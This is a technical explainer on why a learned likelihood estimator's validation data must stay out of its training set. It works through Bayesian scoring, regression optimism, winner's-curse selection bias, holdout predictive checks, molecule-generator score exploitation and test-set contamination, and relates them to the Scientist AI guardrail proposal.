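# Keeping Validation Data Out of a Learned Likelihood Estimator's Training Set

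## Theories, learned likelihoods and held-out checks

Held-out validation means testing a model on data that played no part in making it. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers do this routinely, because a model that fits the data used to make it may only have learned chance patterns in them. Validation is harder when the test depends on a second model, as it can in some proposed AI systems. In these systems, a theory generator proposes theories about the world, and a neural network called the likelihood estimator estimates how probable the observed data are under each theory. Developers can check a promising theory on held-out data, but if the theory does not specify how probable those data are, the network has to estimate this. If the network has already trained on the same data, its errors can recur in the check, and a bad theory can pass.

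An imaginary laboratory wants to know how a compound protects cells from heat. It has run 400 experiments, each with 25 cell cultures in an incubator. Each culture has one record, so there are 10,000 in all. A record gives the dose the culture received and whether it survived. All 25 cultures in an experiment shared the same incubator temperature, which nobody logged. A theory generator has proposed 1,000 theories of how the compound works, and a single learned estimator scores them all.

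### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A theory, for present purposes, is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to possible observations. Its likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Its prior is the probability that the theory has before anyone looks at the data, and its posterior is the probability it has afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) ÷ P(data)

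The vertical bar means "given". P(data) is the same for every theory, so comparing two theories requires only their priors and likelihoods.

Suppose 18 of the 25 cultures in one experiment survive. Each culture's chance of survival is 0.7 under theory A and 0.5 under theory B. The likelihood of these outcomes under A is 0.7¹⁸ × 0.3⁷, which is about 12 times the likelihood under B. If the two theories had equal prior probabilities, A now has a posterior probability of about 92 per cent.

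Theories A and B need not start with equal probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that favours short theories. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. (The length depends on the language used to write the theory, which the paper leaves open.) If A is ten bits longer than B, the same experiment leaves A's probability at about 1 per cent, and it takes three experiments with that result to bring it above 50 per cent.

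Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives extremely small numbers, so people usually add logarithms instead. The log score of a prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It is measured in nats, and higher is better. Under theory A, each survival scores −0.36 and each death −1.20, for a total of −14.8 nats over the 25 cultures. Theory B totals −17.3. The difference of 2.5 nats is the natural logarithm of the earlier factor of 12.

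### Why broad theories need a learned likelihood

Theory A is easy to score because it names a number for every record. Most interesting theories do not. Take one that makes survival depend on the temperature of the incubator, which nobody logged. To find the probability of a record under that theory, one has to go through every temperature the incubator might have had, work out the probability of the record in each case, and add up the results, weighted by how probable each case is:

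p(x | θ) = Σ p(z | θ) × p(x | z, θ), summed over all z

Here θ is the theory, x is the record and z is one possible state of the unobserved causes. Suppose that, under the theory, the incubator has a 20 per cent chance of running warm, and a culture has a 30 per cent chance of surviving in a warm incubator and an 80 per cent chance in a normal one. The probability of survival is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. This sum is easy because it covers only two cases, but thirty yes-or-no causes would produce more than a billion, and a theory written in ordinary prose may not even list its causes.

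Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains. Saying how likely it is that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires considering snow, sleet and every other kind of weather, and also whether somebody turned on the sprinklers. The rule for summing over these possibilities is called the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor that violates this law gives answers that vary with how the question is broken up.

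At the scale of a general scientific AI, both the theories and the data will describe only some aspects of the world, so nearly every likelihood involves a sum too large for any computer to finish. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the system's inference network, which also answers users' questions, to approximate the likelihood of the data under each theory. They consider an older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possible hidden states by a long random walk, but regard it as often slow and inaccurate. A network does most of the computation once, during training, and then produces estimates quickly.

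Neural likelihood estimation is a direct way to train such a network. It requires a simulator, a program that can generate artificial records under any theory in some range. The developer picks a theory θ from the range. The simulator draws the hidden causes with the probabilities θ gives them, and then draws a record x. The developer keeps the pair (θ, x) and discards the hidden causes. After many thousands of repetitions, an optimiser adjusts the weights of a network q(x | θ) to raise its average log score, the mean of log q(x | θ) over the pairs.

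Discarding the hidden causes is the trick. In 1,000 simulated cultures under the temperature theory, about 200 will sit in a warm incubator, and 60 of those will survive; of the other 800, 640 will survive. The training pairs show only that 700 cultures out of 1,000 survived. The prediction with the best average log score is then 0.70, which is what the sum gave, and nobody had to do the sum. The general statement is

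E[log q(x | θ)] = E[log p(x | θ)] − E[KL(p ‖ q)]

where E is the average over simulated pairs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the true probabilities p and the estimated ones q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Nothing in the network can change the first term on the right, so the only way to raise the score is to close the gap.

That result concerns an average, and it guarantees full agreement only with unlimited simulations and a large enough network. Real estimators differ from the true likelihood, typically most for theories unlike those in the simulations. For a given theory and record, the estimator error is the estimated log likelihood minus the true one.

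Some of this error may be systematic. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to apply. For example, the equations of quantum physics may be correct for a large molecule, but a network with limited computing power cannot compute what they imply for it, so it will assign a higher likelihood to an approximate theory from chemistry. Bengio and colleagues consider this behaviour mostly reasonable, and it probably is for a system that needs usable predictions. It also means that a theory's estimated likelihood partly depends on what the estimator can compute.

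### The Scientist AI

The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. The project aims to build a system that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The estimate is an average over theories, weighted by their posteriors. If theory A has a posterior of 0.92 and assigns harm a probability of 0.01, while theory B has a posterior of 0.08 and assigns it 0.5, the average is about 0.05, most of it due to B. An error in either posterior can therefore change whether the guardrail blocks the action.

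The design still has two parts, but their names have changed. In the 2025 paper they are a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which gives probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call them the generator and the estimator in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from March 2026. By mid-2026 they were the Explainer and the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). *Latent Coherence*, from October, still uses those names.

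The names do not match perfectly. The 2025 world model was meant to produce whole theories in proportion to their posteriors. For each question, the Explainer proposes only a few statements that might help explain the matter, and the Predictor supplies the probability of each. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer. Below, "theory generator" covers the world model, the generator and the Explainer, and "likelihood estimator" covers their counterparts.

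Every version relies mostly on the estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues explicitly accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, so long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. They compare this arrangement to proof theory's division between an untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a verifier in proof theory follows fixed rules that anyone can inspect, whereas the estimator is a trained network, so what it learned depends on its data.

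None of these three documents specifies a validation split, a portion of the data kept out of the estimator's training so that developers can check theories on it. The 2025 paper says that the inference machine could in principle train on synthetic data alone and that developers could also add real data, but it does not set any of the real data aside. It also proposes putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and cites an introduction to conformal prediction. In its most common form, that technique needs a set of examples separate from the training data, and the paper does not specify where those examples would come from.

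The mid-2026 paper describes its data more precisely, including labels for source and date, but it has no validation split either. The Predictor trains on one fixed dataset, and the choice among saved versions of the network is based on measurements from that same dataset. The paper also allows decisions outside the Predictor to be based on "static evaluation suites", but it doesn't specify whether the training data must exclude their contents.

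The paper probably omits a held-out split because its argument doesn't need one. The target is the exact posterior given the dataset, and the safety theorem evaluates the Predictor against that posterior, not against the world. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior itself captures the relevant hazards. They also present requirements for a system, not a finished design, so a later design could add a split without contradicting the paper.

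### Training set, validation set and two kinds of check

The estimator's training set consists of every record that influenced its weights or the choice of its settings. This includes records from pretraining, the early and usually very large phase of training that may have taken place years before and at another organisation. The validation set consists of the records that the developer reserves for checking theories. (Many machine-learning textbooks use "validation set" for the data with which engineers tune a model's settings. Here such data belong to the training set.)

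Leakage is any influence of the validation set on the estimator or the theories before the check. The most obvious case is overlap, where the same record or a copy of it is in both the training and validation sets. Leakage can also happen without overlap, for example if a member of the laboratory studies the validation records and then steers the theory generator towards theories that fit them.

How much the estimator's training set matters depends on what supplies the probabilities. In a direct check, the theory supplies them. Suppose one of the laboratory's 1,000 theories gives a culture a survival probability of 0.9 at the high dose and 0.6 at the low dose. The validation set contains a high-dose culture that survived and a low-dose culture that died. The log scores are log 0.9 = −0.11 and log 0.4 = −0.92. They would be the same if the estimator had trained on both records, or if there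 were no estimator.

In an estimator-scored check, the theory doesn't include a probability for the outcome. According to another of the 1,000 theories, for example, the compound works by stabilising a protein that heat would otherwise unfold. This has implications for survival, but they depend on the temperature, which wasn't logged, the amount of protein in each culture and many other factors. The developer therefore gives the estimator the theory and the record of a surviving culture, and the estimator returns a probability of 0.8, for a log score of −0.22.

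Now suppose the full sum over hidden causes, if it could be computed, would give 0.6. The correct log score would be −0.51, so the estimator's error is +0.29 nats. That error hardly matters on one record, but the same error on each of 25 surviving cultures adds up to 7.2 nats. This inflates the theory's likelihood about 1,300 times, more than enough to cancel the penalty for ten extra bits of length. The developer sees only the 0.8 and cannot tell from it how much is due to estimator error.

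## Why a check on training data repeats the estimator's errors

The estimator gave the surviving culture a probability of 0.8 where the full sum would give 0.6. One equation covers this case and every other:

log q_T(x | θ) = log p(x | θ) + e_T(θ, x)

Here e_T(θ, x) is the estimator's error for record x under theory θ after training on the set T. A different training set would give different weights and therefore different errors. Some of the error would be much the same with any training set, such as error from a network that is too small for the theory. The rest comes from chance outcomes in the records of T. If the estimator scores those same records, the chance outcomes affect the result twice, once through the weights and once through the data.

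### From lucky records to a passing theory

Suppose that 25 cultures, each from a different experiment, received the same unusual dose. The true survival probability at this dose is 0.6. Theories C and D both imply this value, although nobody can do the calculation to derive it from either theory. On average, 15 of the 25 cultures would survive, but by chance 20 do.

The developer includes these records in the estimator's training and pairs each one with the theories under consideration. Training raises the average log score, so the 25 records pull the estimated survival probability at this dose towards 20/25, or 0.8, by an amount that depends on the theory. Theory C includes a threshold near this dose, which the network can use to treat these records differently from the rest. Theory D treats all doses alike, so a higher estimate for these 25 records would worsen the estimates for thousands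 of others. Suppose the estimate ends at 0.8 under C and stays at 0.6 under D.

The 25 records score −12.5 nats with a probability of 0.8 and −14.8 nats with 0.6. The correct score for both theories is −14.8, so the estimator error is +2.3 nats for C and zero for D. This error makes C look about ten times as likely as D, although the data favour neither.

The developer picks C and checks it with the same estimator on the same 25 records. Neither the weights nor the records have changed, so the check repeats the first calculation and gives −12.5 again. On 25 new cultures, about 15 would survive, and the estimator's probability of 0.8 would give C an average score of −19.4 nats, against −16.8 for the correct probability. The error changes sign, from +2.3 to −2.6.

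In a direct check, the estimator's errors can do harm only by affecting which theory is chosen. Suppose theory E itself assigns a survival probability of 0.8 at the unusual dose, while theory F assigns the correct 0.6. An estimator trained on the 25 lucky records may favour E, and E will then score higher than F on those records by the same 2.3 nats. New records solve this problem completely, because 25 new cultures will on average put E 2.6 nats behind F, however large the estimator's errors are. In an estimator-scored check, new records remove the effect of the old luck from the data, but the score still includes the estimator's errors.

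The closest published parallel to an estimator-scored check comes from research on business and public policy. Analysts there often fit a model of outcomes, use it to choose a policy, such as which city each refugee should go to, and then use that model or another to estimate how well the policy will work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, write each prediction as the true expected outcome plus a residual. Optimisation favours decisions with positive residuals, and if the same model is used to evaluate those decisions, the residuals remain in the estimate. Bastani et al. found 53 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that evaluated a policy with a model, 35 of which used the same model to choose the policy.

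### Overlap in a linear regression

For linear regression, one can calculate exactly how much a check on training data understates a model's error. Suppose a developer has 1,000 records, each with 200 known features and one response. The response is a linear function of the features plus random noise with a variance of 1. The developer uses least squares to find the 200 coefficients that minimise the squared error on these records, then tests the fit on fresh responses at the same feature values, a setup statisticians call a fixed design.

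The noise in 1,000 responses can vary in 1,000 independent directions. With 200 free coefficients, the fitted values can follow it in 200 of them, so the fit absorbs a share p/n = 200/1,000 = 0.2 of the noise variance. On the training responses, the absorbed noise disappears from the errors, and the expected squared error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Fresh responses have noise of their own, with a variance of 1, and the fitted values still contain the old noise, with a variance of 0.2. The two are independent, so they add up to 1.2. (If the fresh records also had new feature values, drawn from a normal distribution, the figure would be about 1.25.)

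The 0.8 is lower than the expected error of a perfect model on these data, which is 1.0. If the validation set partly overlaps the training set, the expected error falls between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, if 30 per cent of the validation responses were also in the training set, it would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.08.

Overlap can also reverse a comparison. Suppose only 100 of the features affect the response. A regression on those 100 predicts better than one on all 200, because it absorbs less noise. With a share r of overlap, the expected reading is 1 + (1 − 2r) × p/n, which gives:

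| Overlap | 100 coefficients | 200 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The better model leads by 0.10 when the check uses clean data and by 0.04 at 30 per cent overlap. At 50 per cent the two models tie, and above that the worse one leads.

The gap between fresh and training error is known as optimism. A theorem by the statistician Bradley Efron, which Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, use as their starting point, gives its size for any fitting procedure:

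optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), summed over all n training records

Here yᵢ is the response in record i and ŷᵢ is its fitted value. The covariance measures how much the noise in a response affects its own prediction. For least squares, the covariances sum to p times the noise variance, so the optimism is 2 × 200/1,000 = 0.4, the difference between 1.2 and 0.8. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives an equivalent formula for normal noise, based on how much each fitted value changes when its own response changes by one unit. That change averages 0.2 in this regression.

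The effect on log scores is large. If the noise is normal with a variance of 1, a record's log score is a constant minus half its squared error. An optimism of 0.4 in squared error therefore inflates the log score by 0.2 nats per record, or 200 nats over 1,000 records.

A large neural network may be able to fit every training response exactly. Its training error is then zero, and any change in a response changes the fitted value by the same amount. Patil and colleagues point out that some models of this kind predict new data well and others very badly. A check on training data cannot distinguish them, because they all have zero training error.

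### Choosing the best of 1,000 theories

The regression involved one model, whereas the laboratory's estimator scores 1,000 theories and the developer keeps the best. This selection adds another error. Suppose that all K theories are equally good. For each theory, the score used for selection and the score from the check both have an error, averaged over records and measured in nats per record. The errors are jointly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s. They are independent between theories, but the two errors for any one theory have correlation ρ.

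Since the theories are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the largest selection error. On average that error is s × m(K), where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For normal errors with equal spread, a theory with a selection error of a has an expected check error of ρ × a. The winner's expected excess in the check is therefore

excess = ρ × s × m(K)

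For 1,000 theories, m(K) is about 3.24. With s = 0.1 nats, the excess is 0.32 nats per record if ρ = 1, as happens when the same estimator scores the same records twice. The excess is 0.10 nats if ρ = 0.3 and zero if ρ = 0. A correlation of 0.3 could arise if 30 per cent of the error variance came from errors that stay the same for a given theory across sets of records, and the other 70 per cent came from errors that are new in each set.

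An excess of 0.32 nats per record adds up to about 320 nats over 1,000 validation records. Under the prior that favours short theories, that would cancel the penalty for a theory being about 460 bits longer.

The excess grows slowly with the number of theories. A standard approximation used in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) puts m(1,000) between 3.23 and 3.29. The value of m is 1.03 for 4 theories, 1.77 for 16, and about 4.9 for a million. Reducing ρ is therefore much more effective than proposing fewer theories. An independent check removes the excess, whereas going from a million theories to 1,000 lowers it by only a third.

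Real theories will not meet all these assumptions. They may share much of their error, for instance because the estimator scores every theory that involves heat too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. In their model, an error common to all candidates does not affect which one wins, so only the individual part of the error counts in s. If three-quarters of the variance were common to all 1,000 theories, the individual standard deviation would be 0.05 nats and the excess at ρ = 1 would fall from 0.32 to 0.16. The winner's score would still contain the common error, but selection would not have increased that error.

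Theories also differ in quality, so the winner may have won partly because it is better. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), which treats each model's running score as a random walk, finds that such differences can only reduce the excess. By Hu and Tang's formula, the excess at ρ = 1 would be 0.23 if the theories' true scores also varied normally, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats.

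The assumption of normal errors may be the least safe. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves how large the excess can be for independent errors of any distribution. With 1,000 theories and s = 0.1, the maximum is about 2.2 nats, seven times the 0.32 for normal errors. Only an unusual distribution reaches this bound, one in which nearly all errors are slightly negative and an occasional one is very large. But an estimator that is accurate on most theories and badly wrong on a few would have somewhat similar errors, and then 0.32 would be too low.

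Scoring every theory on the same records also helps. A hard record then lowers all the scores together and has less effect on the ranking. Viakhirev and colleagues compared this with giving each theory its own, smaller set of records. For the same total number of records, they found a median of 4.9 times less optimism when all theories shared them. Sharing also makes each theory's score less noisy, because it is based on every record rather than a fraction of them.

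### The condition for a valid check

An estimator-scored check is valid in the sense needed here if the validation data are independent of both the estimator and the chosen theory. The training and validation records should reflect the same laws of nature, but they must not share chance fluctuations. A direct check needs only independence from the chosen theory.

If the developer fixes the weights and chooses the theory before the validation outcomes can influence either, the validation records are ordinary new records for that theory and those weights. Their average score is then an unbiased estimate of the average over all such records, no matter how many theories the developer tried or how greedily the search picked the winner. In a direct check, the only remaining error is the sampling noise of the new records, which is unrelated to the errors that decided the selection, so ρ is zero.

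By the same argument, an estimator-scored check gives an unbiased estimate of the *estimator's* average score for the theory, which is the true average plus the estimator's average error on new records. Independent data remove the excess due to luck in the validation records, but a bias in the model itself can remain. Bastani and colleagues show this for their policy models, even when choosing and checking use separate models trained on separate data.

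### Predictive checks and the double use of data

Bayesian statisticians knew of this problem long before anyone proposed learned likelihood estimators, and they call it double use of the data. It affects the posterior predictive check, a popular test of whether a fitted model can reproduce some feature of the data, such as their average. The statistician fits the model and simulates many replicate datasets from it. The p-value is the fraction of replicates in which the feature is at least as large as in the real data.

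In a calibrated check, the p-value of a correct model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value below 0.05 occurs 5 per cent of the time. In a posterior predictive check, fitting the model has already made the replicates more like the data, so the p-values cluster near 1/2 and models that should fail can pass.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through a simple case. In the model, the data are normal with a known variance and an unknown mean, and the check statistic is their average. After fitting, the model's mean is almost exactly the average of the data. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the spread of the replicates' averages shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With enough data the gap is negligible by comparison, so half of the replicates have a higher average than the real data,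 and the p-value is 1/2. The p-value is also 1/2 if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, even though the model is then badly wrong. A Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the average of the data does not converge as n grows.

Two published methods recalibrate such p-values so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this example they do so for normal and Cauchy data alike, which means that the check still cannot tell them apart. A holdout predictive check fits the model to one part of the data and compares the replicates with another. Its p-values are uniform for normal data, and as the data grow, the probability that it rejects the normal model for Cauchy data approaches 1. (A posterior predictive check of the largest value, instead of the average, could also have caught the problem. The trouble is that one often doesn't know in advance which feature will work.)

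The proof that holdout checks are calibrated applies to large samples of independent records and to features whose sampling distribution approaches a normal one, under standard regularity conditions. Li and Huggins (2022) independently proved much the same result in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. Neither proof directly covers a large neural network, because both rely on the posterior becoming normal as the data grow.

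Splitting the data leaves fewer records for fitting the model and fewer for testing it. Li and Huggins also show that a single split can miss some faults no matter how much data there is. Suppose the true standard deviation is twice what the model assumes. A check of the average at the 5 per cent level rejects the model only about a third of the time, whether there are a thousand records or a million. If the true standard deviation is well below the assumed one, the check almost never rejects the model.

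Their remedy is to divide the data into many blocks, run a split check in each and test whether the resulting p-values are uniform. Under their conditions, the chance of detecting a wrong model then approaches 1 as the data grow. For well-behaved models, they suggest using slightly fewer blocks than the square root of the number of records. For 10,000 independent records, that would be about 91 blocks of 110 records each. Blocks of that size may suffice for a model with a few parameters, but half a block, or 55 records, is too little data to train a useful neural estimator.

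Leaving out one record at a time wastes far less data. The statistician predicts each record from all the others and notes where the actual outcome falls in the predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1. For a good model, these numbers should be close to uniform. No record is used to check a prediction it helped to make. But each record helps to predict all the others, and Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that this makes the numbers depend on one another. The dependence weakens as the data grow and increases with the effective number of parameters. Standard tests of uniformity ignore this dependence, so they reject too few models. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that allow for it by computing a p-value at each point and combining the p-values with a method that tolerates correlation.

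Another 2026 method is closer to a learned estimator. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, consider models that explain each record by hidden variables, as the temperature theory does. They split the data into a training set for fitting the model's parameters, an aggregation set for estimating how the hidden variables are distributed, and a holdout set for checking the model. They divide the error in the simulated average of the chosen feature into four parts, due to any flaw in the model, any approximation in inferring the hidden variables, the finite training set, and the finite aggregation set.

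For a network with a single set of trained weights, their calibration result requires a holdout set that is small relative to both of the other sets. More validation data normally make a check better, but they also make it more sensitive to the estimator's own errors. If imperfect training shifts the average by 0.02 standard deviations, the error is 0.2 standard errors with 100 holdout records and 2 with 10,000, which is large enough that a correct theory will often fail the check.

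Passing this method's check also doesn't show that the model's assumptions about hidden variables are correct. In one of Dutta and Moran's simulations, the model assumed that the hidden variables followed a single normal distribution when they formed two clusters. The check still gave nearly uniform p-values, because it took the distribution of the hidden variables from the aggregation set rather than from the model's assumption. A theory about hidden causes could likewise pass because its predictions match the observations, even if it is wrong about what produced them.

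## How large the distortion is in experiments

The excess of 0.32 nats per record depended on an assumed error size, but two neighbouring fields have measured sizes. In drug design, researchers let programs search for molecules that a learned model scores highly, then compared that score with the scores of separately trained models. In language modelling, researchers deliberately put copies of a test into the training text and measured how much results on that test improved. Neither kind of experiment used an estimator that scores theories, so the numbers are only a guide to scale.

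### Molecules optimised for a learned score

A goal-directed molecule generator proposes molecules, scores them with a learned model and keeps changing them to raise the score. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether molecules optimized for one model's score also score highly under other models. They took three datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of bioactivity measurements. Each lists molecules as active or inactive against one protein (EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2). They split each dataset at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and trained three classifiers.

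The optimisation model trained on the first half, and the generators tried to maximise its score. The model-control model trained on the same half with a different random seed. The data-control model trained on the second half. Both control models scored the molecules throughout the search but had no influence on it. All three were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that voted "active". Chemists usually treat models that differ only in random seed or in which half of the data they trained on as interchangeable.

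The search used three quite different generators. The first creates molecules by mutation and crossover, the second is a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text and retrains on its best ones, and the third moves a swarm of search points through a numerical map of chemical space. The optimisation score rose during the search, but both control scores fell behind it, ended up much lower and sometimes declined.

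The two control models help separate the causes. The model-control model was trained on the same molecules as the optimisation model, so a gap between their scores must come from the random seed. If the data-control score is lower still, the rest of the gap probably comes from chance features of the first half of the data. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting both kinds of bias. They also found that the generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. They advised stopping a search once the control scores stop rising. This requires a control estimator, which is a second estimator that plays no part in the choice. Training it on separate data uses up a large part of the data.

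Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but questioned the explanation. Renz and colleagues had assumed that the three models would agree on ordinary molecules with high scores. To test this, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training anything and divided the remainder as before. They then scored the untouched molecules with all three models. Few of these molecules had high scores, so they added close structural variants of each one. (The variants needed no activity measurements, because the test only compares one model's score with another's.)

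The models already disagreed on molecules that no generator had worked on. Among those with the highest optimisation scores, the optimisation and data-control scores differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, the best of these molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimisation model and below 0.2 with the data-control model.

The datasets were small. The EGFR set had 842 molecules (40 active), the DRD2 set had 842 (59 active), and the JAK2 set had 667 (140 active). After both splits, each EGFR model had only about 18 active molecules to learn from, and two forests trained on different sets of 18 can easily learn different patterns.

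Langevin and colleagues then used the untouched molecules to predict the range that should contain 95 per cent of control scores at each optimisation score. During the search, the control scores never fell below this range. The top-scoring untouched molecules for EGFR and DRD2 also showed the same resemblance to the first half of the data. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the generators exploited anything. But this test is fairly lenient, because the range describes the scores of individual molecules, while the search results are averages over many molecules, which should vary much less. The test could therefore miss a moderate amount of exploitation.

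Langevin and colleagues caution that their result does not rule out exploitation. They then ran two tasks in which the models agreed from the start. For the first, they paired similar molecules tested against another protein, ALDH1, and put one member of each pair in each half of the data. For the second, they kept the JAK2 data but built each forest with 200 trees instead of 100. They also required at least three training molecules at the end of each branch instead of one, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single molecule. In both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score throughout the search.

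This is good evidence that the gap depends on the data and the model. It is weaker evidence about the generators, because Langevin and colleagues also started their searches from the untouched molecules, whereas the original searches started from a random sample of ChEMBL. The new searches may therefore have stayed closer to familiar chemistry. Some of the resulting molecules were still chemically implausible, such as those with long chains held together by sulphur–sulphur bonds, so models that agree with one another can still be wrong about what makes a useful drug.

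Which explanation is right matters less for an estimator-scored check. Picking the molecules with the highest optimisation scores tends to select those whose scores are too high by error, just as picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good theories does, even without a clever search. If we read the EGFR scores as probabilities, the optimisation model gives a top molecule at least 0.5 and the data-control model gives it at most 0.2. For a molecule that proved to be active, the log scores would differ by at least log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats. This figure is rough because a forest's vote shares are not calibrated probabilities. It also measures a disagreement between two models, either of which could be closer to the truth.

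A generator that exploits errors would add to this distortion. A later review, *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, still considers such exploitation a risk, and a greater one when a generator optimises the score than when the score only ranks finished molecules. Likewise, a theory generator has many more chances to find the estimator's errors if it trains on the estimator's scores than if the estimator only ranks its theories.

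### One copy of a test set

In the molecule experiments, the data-control model and the optimisation model had different training data, but neither was trained on the test records. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on test records in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They used the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. The test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

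They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of this test set. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing. Adding copies did not change the total amount of text, so each copy replaced some ordinary web text. A single copy made up about 0.2 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.02 per cent of the largest model's.

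Schaeffer and colleagues measured two things. One was accuracy, the share of problems for which the model wrote a solution with the right answer. The other was the loss on the worked solutions, which is the average log score per token with its sign reversed, so lower is better. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve to the losses of the different models:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

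C is the amount of computation used in training. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E(R), called the irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Its estimated value fell from 3.594 nats per token with no copies to 0.035 with 316 copies.

A single leaked copy took almost all the models below 3.594. According to the fitted curve, no amount of computation on the clean text could have done this. The figure of 3.594 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from five small models trained on one kind of web text, with one training run per setting. A larger model or a corpus with more mathematics might do much better without any leakage. But the comparison between clean and leaked training at the same model size does not depend on the extrapolation, and its direction is clear.

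Accuracy, by contrast, stayed close to the near-zero clean baseline up to about 10 copies, then jumped to its ceiling at around 100. The high accuracy came from memorization, since it fell back to the baseline when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them.

Leakage can change the loss much earlier than it changes accuracy. Suppose a worked solution is 200 tokens long and leakage lowers the loss from 3.6 to 3.5 nats per token. The log score of the whole solution rises from −720 to −700, which makes the solution almost 500 million times as probable under the model. The probability that the model writes it out word for word is still only e⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is zero for practical purposes, so a count of correct answers would not change. Under the prior that favours short theories, however, the 20-nat gain cancels the penalty for 29 extra bits of length.

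An estimator-scored check uses log probabilities, so it can be distorted by amounts of leaked validation data too small to show up in accuracy. For the same reason, testing whether an estimator can reproduce the validation records is a poor way to rule out leakage, because it may reproduce none of them and still give all of them inflated probabilities.

The effect on theories depends on how the estimator combines memorised outcomes with the theory it receives. In the earlier example of theory C, whose threshold was near an unusual dose, a memorised outcome favoured one theory. An estimator might also give a memorised outcome a high probability under every theory. Suppose one theory implies a survival probability of 0.8 for a culture, another implies 0.2, and the culture survived. The correct log scores are −0.22 and −1.61. An estimator that has memorised the survival might return 0.95 in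 both cases, for a log score of −0.05. Over 25 such cultures, the better theory should lead by 35 nats, but the check shows a tie in which both theories look excellent, so the evidence against the worse theory is lost.

Records that only resemble the training data can also receive higher likelihoods. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), loss was lower on held-out text that closely overlapped the training text than on clean held-out text. For a 35-million-parameter model, the difference was 0.126 nats when the training text appeared once and 0.553 nats when it appeared 48 times. Some of this difference is unrelated to training on similar text, because the overlapping examples may be easier to predict. The difference was 0.074 nats for a 50-million-parameter model that never saw the relevant text and 0.579 nats for a model of the same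 size after 48 repetitions, so the repeated training accounts for about half a nat.

### How leaked records fade

Leaked text often enters a model during pretraining, and training on other material may continue long afterwards. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) studied whether the effect of the leaked text wears off. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text with questions from seven multiple-choice tests inserted. Different groups of questions appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and 10,000 questions never appeared. They measured the length of training in "Chinchillas", named after an earlier language model. One Chinchilla is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Schaeffer and colleagues used.

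With one Chinchilla of training and the copies spread at random through the text, the models answered the following percentages of questions correctly:

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 96 |
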